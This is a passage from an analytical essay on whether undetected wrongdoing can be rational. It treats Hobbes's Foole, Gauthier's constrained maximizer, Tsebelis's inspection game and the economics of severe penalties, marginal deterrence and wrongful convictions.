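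Even if exclusion would cost Bruno £2 million, he can expect to profit from cheating for £4,000 as long as the risk of exclusion is below one in 500. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka tried to strengthen Hobbes's case with a principle of disaster avoidance, which says that people set aside their usual calculations of interest when disaster is possible. But people risk disaster whenever they cross a road, and the principle would have to explain why it is irrational for Bruno to run a smaller risk for £4,000.

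Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, argues that Hobbes knew his reply to the Foole failed where nobody could identify the covenant-breaker. Hobbes never asks what happens if the covenant-breaker is safe, although the question is obvious. He removed the words about the covenant-breaker declaring his opinion from the 1668 Latin edition of *Leviathan*. They were the weakest part of the reply, since a secret cheat declares nothing. Kiesselbach also notes that soon after answering the Foole, Hobbes says that a man who acts justly only for the apparent benefit is still unjust, a strange remark from someone who has just defended justice as beneficial.

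Kinch Hoekstra, another Hobbes scholar, thinks Hobbes meant only to show that it is foolish to declare, openly or almost openly, that one is willing to break covenants. A silence and a deletion are weak evidence of what Hobbes privately believed, and he may have cut the words only to tidy the argument. But on Hoekstra's reading too, Hobbes's reply gives a secret cheat no reason to stop.

### How would other people know whom to exclude?

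Vanderschraaf restates Hobbes's reply as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An honest deal is worth 1 to each party, and no deal is worth 0. Cheating an honest partner brings 1 + g, where g is the extra gain. Everyone deals honestly with people who have never cheated an honest partner and refuses to cooperate with those who have. A cheat therefore gets 1 + g once and nothing afterwards, while an honest person gets 1 from each of the m deals that he expects to make. Honesty pays if

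m > 1 + g.

If cheating once is worth as much as five honest deals, honesty is more profitable only for a trader who expects more than five deals, counting the present one. Bruno is more dangerous when he is about to retire, because he has little future trade to lose.

Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that a fixed limit on the number of deals can undo the result, even if the limit is a million. Nobody has a reason to be honest in the last possible deal, since there is no later one to protect. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to be honest in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. This reasoning requires everyone to know the limit, to know that everyone else knows it, and to know that all of them are rational, which is true of few real communities.

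It can also be hard to know who has cheated. Vanderschraaf describes a computer model by Gaylord and D'Andria in which people exchange lists of known cheats when they meet. As long as everyone tells the truth, honest people do better than cheats. When Vanderschraaf let cheats put their victims' names on the lists, cheats did better, because honest people began to punish the innocent. He thinks institutions such as credit bureaus can help by keeping reliable records, but that without them a Foole who lies about his victims can exploit a community that relies on gossip. He concludes that Hobbes's reply to the Foole is inconclusive.

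### A policy of cheating and a single offence

Someone who cheats repeatedly has to escape detection every time. If each offence carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per offence | 1 offence | 20 offences | 100 offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

If each offence carries a 5 per cent risk of being caught, an offender is right to think each time that he will probably get away with it, but over twenty offences he will probably be caught at least once.

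The growing risk doesn't by itself make cheating a bad policy, because the gains grow too. Suppose a clerk can make £500 from a false invoice, with a 5 per cent chance of a £5,000 fine. The expected fine is £250, so one false invoice leaves him £250 better off on average, and twenty leave him £5,000 better off. The result is different if finding one false invoice leads to the others, as it may when an auditor goes back through the files. With twenty false invoices, the clerk then has a 64 per cent chance of paying £100,000 in fines. His expected fine is about £64,000, while the invoices bring in only £10,000.

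Such an auditor can make a career of fraud irrational, but a clerk who forges one invoice and then stops still expects to gain £250. His risk of being caught is 5 per cent, however risky further forgeries would have been. The fact that cheats usually get caught in the end doesn't give him a reason to refrain, because he isn't going to continue.

The sensible knave can use the table too. If he takes only opportunities with a risk of one in a thousand, his chance of being caught in twenty offences is 2 per cent. Hume's best reply was that knaves are bad at keeping to this plan, because they mean to cheat moderately and secretly but then give in to temptation. Even if only one in ten of the knave's supposedly safe offences in fact carries a risk of one in five, his chance of detection over twenty offences rises to about 34 per cent. Most people therefore have a good reason not to trust their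 own judgement of what is safe, although someone who knows that the only witness is dead has much less reason to doubt it.

### The Invisible Foole

Vanderschraaf asks whether a community could deter an offender whom it cannot identify. He gives the Foole the shepherd's ring and adds the power to look like someone else. This "Invisible Foole" can make an agreement disguised as another person and disappear when his turn comes to keep it. The Foole cares only about external goods such as money and other people's labour, so appeals to a clear conscience or a healthy soul don't move him.

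In the model, a person who cheats an honest partner can normally restore his good standing by dealing honestly once. If the Invisible Foole cheats while disguised as another man, the community blames that man. Others won't deal with him again until he has cooperated with a partner who gives him nothing in return.

Vanderschraaf's first answer is that the ring may stop working. Suppose that in each period the community has some chance of discovering who has used it, and that everyone refuses ever again to cooperate with a known ring-user. If that chance is high enough, and people think it likely enough that their dealings will continue, the Invisible Foole does worse by cheating than by being honest. Similarly, a burglar who left blood at the scene before DNA testing existed was safe only until someone invented the test. But this answer depends on detection becoming possible later, so it doesn't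 settle whether cheating is irrational if the ring never fails.

His second answer assumes that the ring works perfectly. Each time people meet a cheat, they may lose patience and never deal honestly with anyone again. Their later partners suffer, and some of them lose patience too. Distrust spreads until cooperation collapses, and the Invisible Foole loses the honest partners he was exploiting. Vanderschraaf calls this indirect punishment, because it harms the offender by harming everyone. If people react this way and future dealings are likely enough, the Invisible Foole should be honest even though nobody will ever discover him.

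The deterrence condition still applies, with p as the chance that the offence brings down cooperation and f as what the offender would lose in the collapse. In a village of twenty families, one theft might make people lock their doors and stop lending tools. In a large city, one thief adds very little to distrust, and other thieves may destroy trust whatever he does. People whose card details are stolen usually get a new card and keep shopping.

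Vanderschraaf judged both answers inconclusive. The Invisible Foole has no reason to assume in advance that the people around him are so unforgiving, and historical stories of tyrants who fell and suffered for it are weak evidence that they are. Vanderschraaf claims to have shown that such an offender can, under the right conditions, have a self-interested reason to be just.

Neither answer covers an offence that the victim never notices. The Invisible Foole's victims know that somebody has cheated them. But if Bruno understates the price of the timber and Anna believes him, she doesn't know that there has been an offence. She doesn't lose patience or spread distrust, so Bruno isn't punished, directly or indirectly.

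### Guilt and distrust

One witness is present at every offence, however well hidden. The offender knows what he did, so an internal sanction such as guilt has a detection probability of 1. If c is what guilt costs him, the offence is irrational when

pf + c > g.

When p is zero, the condition becomes c > g. A man who would feel too guilty to rob a friend for £10,000 has a self-interested reason not to do it for £4,000, even if he knows he won't be caught.

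*Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (Robson, 2015) used this idea to strengthen Hobbes's reply. Robson focused on people who cheat secretly over a long period. He conceded that someone with three months to live who can cheat undetected and put the money towards something that matters to him may be acting quite reasonably.

His guilt argument starts with a person who has never broken an agreement. The first breach may be so painful that no gain makes up for it. Each later breach hurts less than the one before, but the guilt from all of them adds up. Eventually the offender may stop feeling guilty altogether. With no conscience to restrain him, he then cheats more often, becomes more likely to be discovered, and faces the exclusion that Hobbes described.

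Robson suggests that if the first breach is painful enough, nobody could become a habitual cheat without first doing something irrational. This doesn't follow for someone who plans ahead. Suppose each breach brings in £4,000, and the guilt is as bad as losing £10,000 for the first breach and £500 for each later one. The cheat is £6,000 worse off after one breach but £1,000 better off after three, so someone who plans to commit all three could rationally commit the first.

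Robson found two weak points in his own argument. Some people have already dulled their conscience in other ways before they break an important agreement, so the first breach may do them little harm. Practice may also make a cheat better at avoiding detection, which could offset the risk of cheating more often. Robson concluded that the guilt argument seems to hold for many people but not for all. He added that nobody can know in advance how badly guilt will affect him, and that a rational person would take this uncertainty seriously. That is true, but the person may also turn out to feel hardly any guilt, and that possibility counts in calculating expected utility too.

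His other argument is that cheating destroys a cheat's trust in other people, even if nobody discovers him. A successful cheat learns how easy cheating is and wonders whether his friends and partners are cheating him too. Each success gives him more evidence that others could succeed, until he can trust nobody and his life becomes miserable.

Robson considered the objection that in a society already full of cheats, a person might need to cheat to protect himself. Robson's reply relies on a disputed view in decision theory, that people should choose the act that gives them the best evidence of a good outcome. If other people are much like this person, his being honest is evidence that they will be honest too. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice matter will reject this reply, because keeping a secret promise doesn't cause anyone else to keep theirs.

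The argument from distrust is also weak against a single offence. Robson noted that someone who has cheated successfully only a few times may attribute his success to luck, so he learns little about other people. Guilt is the stronger reason here, because it can outweigh the gain from one perfectly hidden act. If most people would feel enough guilt to do so, an undetectable offence does not refute the broad thesis. But c is close to zero for a person without a conscience, and threatening punishment was appealing because it would restrain even him.

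A society can try to give its children a conscience, but legislators can't set the result as they can set a fine, and people may learn to feel guilty about the wrong things. Someone brought up to put loyalty to his gang first may feel guilty when he tells the police the truth.

### Mill and Sidgwick on internal sanctions

John Stuart Mill gave guilt a central place in his account of why people obey morality. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he divided sanctions into external and internal ones and spent much longer on the internal ones. He criticised Bentham for leaving a person's own moral feelings out of his four sanctions. Harrison (2001), in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, replies that adding them makes no fundamental difference. If remorse is just an unpleasant feeling, it deters wrongdoing the way the prospect of a hangover deters drinking, and it may be mild, as a hangover may be.

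Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), asked whether legal, social and internal sanctions together make it in everyone's interest to do their duty. Social sanctions include public disapproval, and he took the internal ones to be the pleasure of acting well and the absence of remorse. He concluded that duty and interest usually coincide, but not always. He observed that a few thoroughly selfish people at least seem happier than most unselfish ones.

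The sanctions can also conflict. A person's conscience may forbid what his neighbours admire, so he has to choose between remorse and their contempt. Even all the sanctions combined may therefore not favour the right act.

Sidgwick took the remaining gap seriously because he believed that rationality requires each person to pursue his own happiness and also to count everyone's happiness equally. If the two can conflict, the requirements of rationality are contradictory. In the first edition of his book, he wrote that without a solution "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos". Harrison thinks Sidgwick despaired too soon, because two principles that agree nearly all the time can guide people well enough in practice. That reply may satisfy a defender of the modest thesis, but it does not help establish the universal thesis.

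Sidgwick also distinguished a person's interest from the threats that motivate him. He thought it irrational to care less about a pain merely because it is further off. On this view, someone who is undeterred by a prison sentence because it is distant may still be acting against his own interest. That makes more offences irrational, but only those for which the offender has some chance of being punished.

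An all-seeing God would make wrongdoing irrational even when no person detects it, since he would know of it and could punish it as severely as he liked. Hobbes added, after his reply to the Foole, that keeping covenants is the only way to heaven. People who believe this may behave well when no one else is watching. But the Foole doesn't believe in God, and a society cannot make divine punishment more likely by passing a law.

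### The reconciliation project

The "reconciliation project" is Kavka's name for the attempt to show that acting morally is compatible with rational self-interest. According to Vanderschraaf, Kavka thought that most philosophers of his time considered it doomed. Vanderschraaf divides the attempts into two traditions. Hobbes and Hume appealed to the benefits that just people get from others, while Plato appealed to something good in justice itself.

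Plato's answer to the ring belongs to the second tradition. Socrates argues that injustice corrupts the soul and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune anyone can suffer. On this view, a man can feel no guilt about his crimes and still have ruined himself. If Socrates is right, every injustice is irrational, even when nobody detects it. But it would be irrational without any threat of punishment, so society did not make it so. The Foole, who thinks of his interest in terms of money and safety, would also deny that he has lost anything.

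Kavka, who worked in Hobbes's tradition, argued that people should choose rules to live by rather than judge each act separately, because they make mistakes about which offences are safe. A rule of always keeping covenants may well serve Bruno better than a rule of breaking them whenever it looks profitable. It is less clear that it serves him better than a rule of keeping them except when the gain is very large and the only evidence has burned. Kavka acknowledged that self-interest favours a violation if the gain is large enough and the chance of punishment small enough.

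The philosopher David Gauthier offered a bolder solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted straightforward maximizers, who do whatever brings them the most utility on each occasion, with constrained maximizers, who keep to fair terms of cooperation with people they expect to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer because other people can tell to some extent what we are like, and they will cooperate only with those they trust.

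The card-game payoffs (3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for exploiting a cooperator) show how this could work. Suppose that potential partners see through a straightforward maximizer with probability t and then defect against him. On average he gets

5(1 − t) + t = 5 − 4t.

If partners always recognise a constrained maximizer, he gets 3, so he does better whenever t is greater than 0.5. If they wrongly distrust him one time in five, and both sides then defect, his average falls to 2.6, and he does better only when t is greater than 0.6.

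Gauthier's idea improves on Hobbes's reply because it doesn't depend on anyone discovering the offence. Anna never has to find out what happened to the £4,000. If she could see beforehand that Bruno was the sort of man who would keep it, she would never have trusted him with the timber, and he would have lost the honest profit too. The chance of detecting his character can be high even when the chance of detecting his act is zero. But a good enough actor escapes this too. If people see through him only three times in ten, he averages 3.8 points and does better than an honest man.

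Even where people can read each other's characters, the argument doesn't show that someone who benefits from having a disposition should also act on it. Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates the gap. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon, which would make you ill for a day. You receive the money before you are due to drink. Intending to drink earns you the money, but by the afternoon, drinking can only make you ill. Similarly, Bruno benefits from being honest while Anna is deciding whether to trust him, but once he has the money and she can never find out, honesty costs him £4,000. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The example suggests instead that Bruno would do best to be honest until the money arrives and then stop, if he could manage it.

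A defender can reply that people who can switch off their honesty in this way would look untrustworthy from the start. That gives Bruno a reason to want honesty he can't switch off. But if he found that he could cheat once he had the money, the reply doesn't show that he would lose anything by doing so.

Gauthier also asked people to do more than keep their promises. His constrained maximizer follows terms that rational people would have agreed on in an imaginary bargain. Bruno made an agreement with Anna and got something for it, but he never took part in the imaginary bargain. It is hard to see why a purely selfish man should accept a loss now because he would have agreed to it in a situation he was never in. For almost any act, however foolish, one can imagine a situation in which he would have gained by promising to do it.

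Finally, the constraints protect only people who are worth cooperating with. Suppose Bruno finds a dying stranger on an empty road with £4,000 in his coat. The stranger will never trade with Bruno or warn anyone about him, so Bruno gains nothing by being the sort of man who would leave the money alone. Gauthier forbade people to improve their position by making others worse off before they bargain, but that rule applies among people who intend to cooperate, and Bruno has no reason to cooperate with the stranger. Robbing him is clearly wrong, but Gauthier's argument doesn't show that it is irrational.

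A more recent attempt, Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018), has run into related trouble. Moehler tried to derive a moral principle from self-interest for conflicts in which people share no moral ideals and are ready to fight. His principle gives each side enough to meet its basic needs, if there is enough to go round, and divides the rest according to bargaining power. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, modelled the conflict as a repeated game in which two players must settle on the same rule for dividing some goods or else fight over them. They found that Moehler's principle is the only rational choice if one adds assumptions that go beyond the standard conception of rationality. Even a successful derivation would not apply to the owner of the ring, who can cheat in secret, because any player in this game who departs from the agreed rule starts a fight.

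## What goes wrong when penalties are made very severe?

A legislator can try to make up for a low probability of detection, p, with a more severe penalty, f. The deterrence condition, pf > g, where g is the offender's gain, treats p and f as independent. But offenders, jurors and police officers all respond to harsher penalties, and their responses can lower p or make the offences worse.

### Marginal deterrence

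One of Bentham's rules for fitting punishments to offences is that if a man could commit either of two offences, the punishment for the greater should be enough to make him prefer the lesser. Another is that every part of the harm should carry some punishment. Bentham pointed out that if a man suffers no more for giving ten blows than for giving five, the last five go unpunished.

Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a paper that first appeared in 1970, gave the example of a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars, and who may as well take $5,000. If the lesser offence brings a gain of g₁ and the greater one g₂, a selfish offender prefers the lesser only when

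p₂f₂ − p₁f₁ > g₂ − g₁.

The thief gains an extra $4,995 from the larger theft, which doesn't increase his expected punishment if he is equally likely to be caught either way.

Punishing a lesser crime as severely as murder can make murder rational. Suppose poaching is punishable by death, and a lone warden catches Carl with a deer he has poached. Carl considers his own death as bad as losing £2 million. If he surrenders, he will certainly hang. If he shoots the warden, the police have a 30 per cent chance of catching him, so his expected loss is only £600,000. If the penalty were a £20,000 fine for poaching and death for murder, he would lose £20,000 by surrendering and an expected £600,000 by shooting, so he would surrender.

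If the threat of hanging deters someone from both poaching and murder, he needs no reason to prefer poaching to murder. A defender of severe penalties can therefore reply that the threat should have kept Carl out of the reserve. But some people will poach anyway, because they are desperate or think they won't be caught, and the harsher the penalty for poaching, the more dangerous they are to the wardens. Reducing the penalty protects the wardens but tempts more people to poach. If there is a limit to how severe a punishment can be, a society can't punish every offence at that limit and still punish the worse ones more.

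Stigler noted that a state also tries harder to catch people who commit larger crimes, so p, like f, can rise with the gravity of the offence. This gives some marginal deterrence even when the penalties are equal. It can't help the warden, because Carl is already certain to be punished if he surrenders.

### Do real penalties follow the theory?

If legislators and judges care about marginal deterrence, worse offences should bring longer sentences. Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, tested this with a 2004 survey of 18,185 inmates of American state and federal prisons. They analysed the 7,963 who had sentences of definite length and gave complete information, and ranked their offences by severity using the federal sentencing guidelines. On average across the states, sentences were 2.1 per cent longer for each additional level of severity. Sentences increased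 with severity in all but two states, but the average increase was small. At that rate, an offence ten levels worse brings a sentence only about 23 per cent longer.

People who believe that offenders should get what they deserve would also grade penalties, so graded penalties alone don't show that anyone was thinking about deterrence. Crino and colleagues therefore tested two further predictions. The first was that sentences would be longer in states with a heavier maximum penalty, because those states can raise their lesser penalties and still keep them graded. The second was that sentences would be shorter in states where policing costs more, because those states would aim for less deterrence. They found that sentences were 20 to 30 per cent longer in states with a death-penalty law, and 3 to 6 per cent shorter where police wages were 10 per cent higher.

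Voters who like harsh punishment might favour both the death penalty and long sentences, which would explain the first result without marginal deterrence. Crino and colleagues replied that such voters would lengthen all sentences equally, whereas the death penalty was associated with larger increases for worse crimes. This helps their case, but these voters could also want to be especially harsh towards serious offenders.

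They also found that steeper penalties went with less serious offences among inmates, as they should if marginal deterrence works. But the survey covers only people in prison, and a state that locked up more petty thieves would lower the average seriousness of inmates' offences even if nobody had been deterred. The analysis also excludes people serving life or awaiting execution, who include many of the offenders with the least to lose from another crime. The study is better evidence about how states punish than about how offenders respond.

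### Resistance to punishment

Hobbes faced a version of Carl's problem. He wanted fear of punishment to hold society together, but he also believed nobody can give up the right to defend himself. A condemned man may therefore resist the officers who come to punish him, even though the state has the right to send them. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes also allowed that men who all expect death for a capital crime may join together to defend one another.

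Petrakis (2019) argues in *Punishment, Self-Defence, and Madness in Hobbes's Leviathan* that the right to resist punishment threatens Hobbes's whole project. Nearly everyone commits some offence at some time. If each offender may resist, a minor crime can lead to increasingly violent confrontations with the state. People who foresaw this might refuse to set up a state, since they would expect to have to fight it one day.

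Petrakis proposes that offenders have a right to resist punishment only when it threatens death or extreme suffering. He thinks Hobbes extended the right to other punishments only because Hobbes assumed they were likely to lead to one or the other. Under this proposal, offenders in a country without execution or torture would have no right to resist.

Severe penalties give offenders a reason to resist arrest, whether or not they have a right to. A fugitive who faces one year in prison, and five more if he fights the police, does better to go quietly unless fighting gives him a good chance of escape. If he already faces execution, fighting can't add to his sentence. If the police then need ten officers for an arrest that two could have made, they can make fewer arrests with the same budget, which lowers p, the probability of punishment.

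### Punishing the innocent

The deterrence condition assumes that people who obey the law are safe from punishment. Suppose that courts mistakenly punish law-abiding people with probability e. Obeying the law then has an expected cost of ef, while offending brings g − pf. Offending is worse than obeying only if g − pf is less than −ef, so the deterrence condition becomes

(p − e)f > g.

If an offender's chance of being punished (p) is 0.10, a law-abiding person's chance (e) is 0.02, and the penalty (f) is 1,000, the expected punishment is 100 for offending and 20 for obeying the law. The threat therefore deters only offences worth less than 80 to the offender. To deter someone who would gain 100, the penalty must exceed 1,250, rather than the 1,000 that would apply if innocent people were never punished. If e is as high as p, no penalty will deter anyone, because obeying the law doesn't make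 punishment less likely.

Stigler likewise wrote that convicting innocent people encourages crime. He observed that the authorities could easily catch most of the guilty if nobody limited how many innocent people they charged and convicted. Suppose the courts accept weaker evidence, which raises the chance of convicting a guilty person (p) from 10 to 15 per cent and the chance of convicting an innocent one (e) from 2 to 9 per cent. They convict more offenders, but the deterrent falls from 80 to 60.

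A more severe penalty deters more as long as wrongdoers are more likely to be punished than innocent people (p > e), but it also makes every wrongful punishment worse. Doubling the penalty f from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the deterrent from 80 to 160 and each law-abiding person's expected loss from 20 to 40. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the courts would punish about 200 people in a perfectly law-abiding town of 10,000, and harsher penalties would only make those 200 suffer more.

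Leaning towards conviction raises both the chance of punishing the guilty (p) and the chance of punishing the innocent (e), so its effect on deterrence depends on which rises more. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) varied the balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty in an experiment on stealing. Stealing fell most when they combined a procedure that leaned towards conviction with a penalty other than a fine. They suggested that procedures that favour the defendant, and fines, express moral condemnation less effectively. If they are right, their subjects responded to moral condemnation as well as to the expected sanction.

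### Reluctant juries

Jurors who are afraid of punishing an innocent person may want stronger evidence when the penalty is harsher. A juror might think that imprisoning an innocent person for one year is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that each further year adds the same amount of harm. If the sentence were one year, she would convict when she thought the defendant was more likely guilty than not. If it were nine years, a wrongful conviction would be nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she would need to be more than 90 per cent sure. For a 99-year sentence, she would need to be more than 99 per cent sure.

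The economist James Andreoni argued in 1991 that very large penalties can be counterproductive because they make jurors reluctant to convict. Juries showed a similar reluctance in eighteenth-century England, where stealing goods worth more than twelve pence was in principle punishable by death. The jurist William Blackstone reported that juries often valued much more expensive goods at less than twelve pence, which he called a kind of "pious perjury".

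Even so, if the sentence rises from one year to nine, and each year in prison is equally bad for the offender, the expected sanction falls only if the chance of conviction drops to less than a ninth of its former level. That is unlikely when most offenders leave fingerprints or appear on film. It is more likely for an offence where the evidence is usually one person's word against another's, because jurors can rarely be 90 per cent sure. A more demanding jury also convicts fewer innocent people, which lowers e, the chance that an innocent person is convicted. The deterrent, (p − e)f, may therefore weaken less than one would expect from the conviction rate.

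### Offenders who hide better

Severe penalties also give offenders more reason to lower their chance of being caught. Suppose a clerk who forges an invoice has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and can halve it by paying £300 for a set of false records. If the fine is £5,000, the records would reduce his expected fine by only £250, so he doesn't buy them. If the fine is £10,000, they reduce it by £500, so he does. He then pays £300 for the records and faces an expected fine of £500. Doubling the fine has raised his expected cost from £500 to £800, rather than to the £1,000 it would have been without the records.

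The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that offenders' efforts to avoid being caught weaken the case for the largest possible fine. Unlike money paid in fines, this effort is wasted. It also reduces the saving from cutting the police budget, because the police need more resources to find people who hide well.

Even if a rational offender can spend money to avoid being caught, a harsher penalty won't make him more likely to offend. Suppose he gains g from the crime, faces a penalty f if caught, and has a probability p(x) of being caught after spending x on concealment. He chooses x to minimize his expected cost, x + p(x)f, and offends if that minimum is less than g. Raising f increases x + p(x)f for every x that leaves him some risk of being caught and never reduces it, so the minimum can't fall. But a harsher penalty can lead him to conceal the crime in a more harmful way. If a robber's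 easiest way to avoid detection is to kill the only witness, a harsher penalty for robbery may prevent some robberies and turn others into murders.

### The inspection game

The police also decide how hard to look for offenders, and how much they patrol depends partly on whether people break the law. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, accused Becker and other economists of treating the police like the weather, which isn't affected by what people decide to do. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

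*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives a simple version of his game. A citizen gains g by committing an offence but loses f if an inspector checks on him. The inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r for discovering an offence. The table uses g = 100, f = 200, k = 20 and r = 100, and shows the citizen's payoff first in each cell.

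| Citizen's choice | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Offend | −100, 80 | 100, 0 |
| Obey | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the citizen and the inspector do, one of them would have done better by choosing differently. If the citizen offends, the inspector should inspect. If the inspector inspects, the citizen should obey. But if the citizen obeys, the inspector should save the cost of inspecting, and if the inspector doesn't inspect, the citizen should offend. In the only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only his own behaviour, both act unpredictably, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between his two options.

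If the inspector inspects with probability p, the citizen expects g − pf from offending and 0 from obeying. He is indifferent when

p = g/f.

If the citizen offends with probability q, the inspector expects qr − k from inspecting and 0 from not inspecting. He is indifferent when

q = k/r.

With a penalty of 200, the inspector inspects half the time and the citizen offends 20 per cent of the time. Raising the penalty to 1,000 reduces the inspection rate to 10 per cent but leaves the offence rate at 20 per cent, because the penalty does not affect the inspector's payoffs. In both cases the expected sanction, pf, is 100, equal to the gain from offending. However severe the penalty, the deterrence condition is never met, because the inspector inspects less often until the citizen is again indifferent between offending and obeying.

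Tsebelis concluded that, like harsher penalties, welfare policies that make obeying the law more attractive reduce policing and leave the offence rate unchanged. To reduce offences, a society has to change the inspector's incentives. In the example, halving the cost of inspecting lowers the offence rate from 20 to 10 per cent.

Tsebelis put his conclusion in the title of a later paper, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He accepted that a harsher penalty might reduce offences in the short run, before the police noticed the change and adjusted. The model doesn't show how long that adjustment would take. If a police force takes ten years to shrink, a reduction in offences over that period would matter to a legislator.

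### Replies to Tsebelis

Tsebelis's result depends on the police being free to inspect less once people obey the law. Suppose instead that the legislature fixes patrols in advance, so that the police inspect 51 per cent of the time whether or not anyone offends. With a penalty of 200, the expected sanction is 102, and nobody has reason to offend for a gain of 100. If the penalty rises to 1,000, an inspection rate of 11 per cent is enough to deter offences. Severe penalties then save money on policing, as in the argument for maximal fines, and offences stay at zero.

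Tsebelis considered the case where the police choose their inspection rate first, and claimed that the equilibrium stays the same. If the police inspected more than the equilibrium rate, offences would stop, and they would then want to inspect less. This is true if they can change the rate later, but a binding commitment would prevent that. It is unclear whether anyone could sustain such a commitment, since it would mean continuing to pay officers to patrol streets where no offences occur.

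Repeated play may reduce offending. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), a published exchange about the game, the political scientist William Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly rather than once. A police force that expects to patrol the same town for years has a reason to keep patrolling when crime is low, because it knows offences will return if it stops. If it cares enough about preventing them, it can hold the offence rate below k/r.

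The result also fails if the police are already doing all they can. Suppose they have enough officers to inspect only 30 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 200, the expected sanction is at most 60, so everyone offends and every officer is busy. With a penalty of 400, an inspection rate of 25 per cent is enough to make citizens indifferent, and the offence rate falls from 100 to 20 per cent. Further increases in the penalty have no effect on the offence rate. Police forces with a long backlog of unsolved crimes may well already be doing all they can.

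Alternatively, the penalty may affect the inspector's payoffs. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a game in which the inspector collects the fine and loses as much from a missed offence as the offender gains. If inspection always finds the offence, the equilibrium offence rate is k/(g + f), where k is the cost of inspecting, g is the offender's gain and f is the fine. With a gain of 100 and an inspection cost of 60, raising the fine from 200 to 1,000 cuts the offence rate from 20 to about 5 per cent. The larger fine makes catching an offender worth more to the inspector, so he is willing to inspect even when offences are rarer.

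In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis reported that his conclusion still held when both sides were uncertain about each other's payoffs, and when they had more than two options. But in his 1989 paper, the argument from uncertainty applied only as the uncertainty became very small. Larger differences between officers can change the result. Suppose each officer patrols only if the offence rate is above some level, and these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. With a penalty of 200, half the officers must patrol to keep citizens indifferent, which requires an offence rate of 20 per cent. With a penalty of 1,000, only the keenest tenth must patrol, which requires an offence rate of 4 per cent, so the harsher penalty reduces both patrols and offences.

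### Testing the game in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experimental design to test the game's predictions. Rauhut and Junker then reported two experiments with a total of 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. They then played 30 rounds as either citizens or inspectors, in groups of two of each that changed every round. Each citizen could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one citizen, and received 10 if that citizen had stolen.

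The penalty for a thief who was caught was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the lower penalty and the other with the higher one, so practice or boredom could not explain the difference in behaviour. According to the theory, raising the penalty should have reduced inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left thefts at 50 per cent.

Both thefts and inspections fell under the harsher penalty, and the effect on thefts was stronger. Inspectors responded to the penalty less than the theory predicted. They inspected less often than the predicted 83 per cent of the time when the penalty was low, and more often than the predicted 20 per cent when it was high. At these rates, stealing was profitable on average under the low penalty and unprofitable under the high one. The harsher penalty therefore made theft irrational, as in the old argument, but some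 people still stole.

Rauhut and Junker compared the results with computer simulations of players who make mistakes in judging what others will do or in choosing their own actions. They concluded that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. It would be awkward to defend the argument for severe penalties this way, because its first premise is that people choose the option with the highest expected utility.

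But rational players could also have produced these results. The inspectors all faced the same monetary payoffs, but some may have enjoyed catching thieves or disliked spying on people. Such differences could make both thefts and inspections fall, just as they do among the officers who patrol at different offence rates. The subjects also had only 15 rounds at each penalty and saw only the choices of the people they were matched with, so even careful players had little chance to learn how often others stole or inspected.

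### Crime that comes in cycles

In other versions of the game, people copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which people on a grid interact with their four nearest neighbours and tend to imitate the more successful ones. Each person is a criminal, an inspector or an ordinary person who neither offends nor inspects.

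When both the gain from crime and the cost of inspection are small compared with the fine, crime rises and falls in cycles. Crime spreads because criminals do well among ordinary people, and then inspection spreads because inspectors do well among criminals. Once criminals are scarce, ordinary people do better than inspectors because they don't pay for inspections, and as their numbers grow, crime spreads again. Helbing and colleagues concluded that general claims such as "increasing the fine reduces criminal activity" tend to be wrong, because the effect of a change depends on the conditions.

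Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, added inspectors who put in a third or two-thirds of the full effort and receive a correspondingly smaller reward. Crime never disappeared, though this variety reduced it when the temptation to offend was low. Otherwise, the mix usually did no better than a single type of inspector, and sometimes did worse.

These models describe a neighbourhood that polices itself better than they describe a country with a professional police force. Their inspectors are volunteers who give up, and may even turn to crime, when inspecting no longer benefits them, whereas police officers are paid even when there is little crime. In Helbing's model, crime disappears under some conditions, but only because everyone becomes an inspector and spends effort watching neighbours who are also inspectors.

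## What makes the enforcers enforce?

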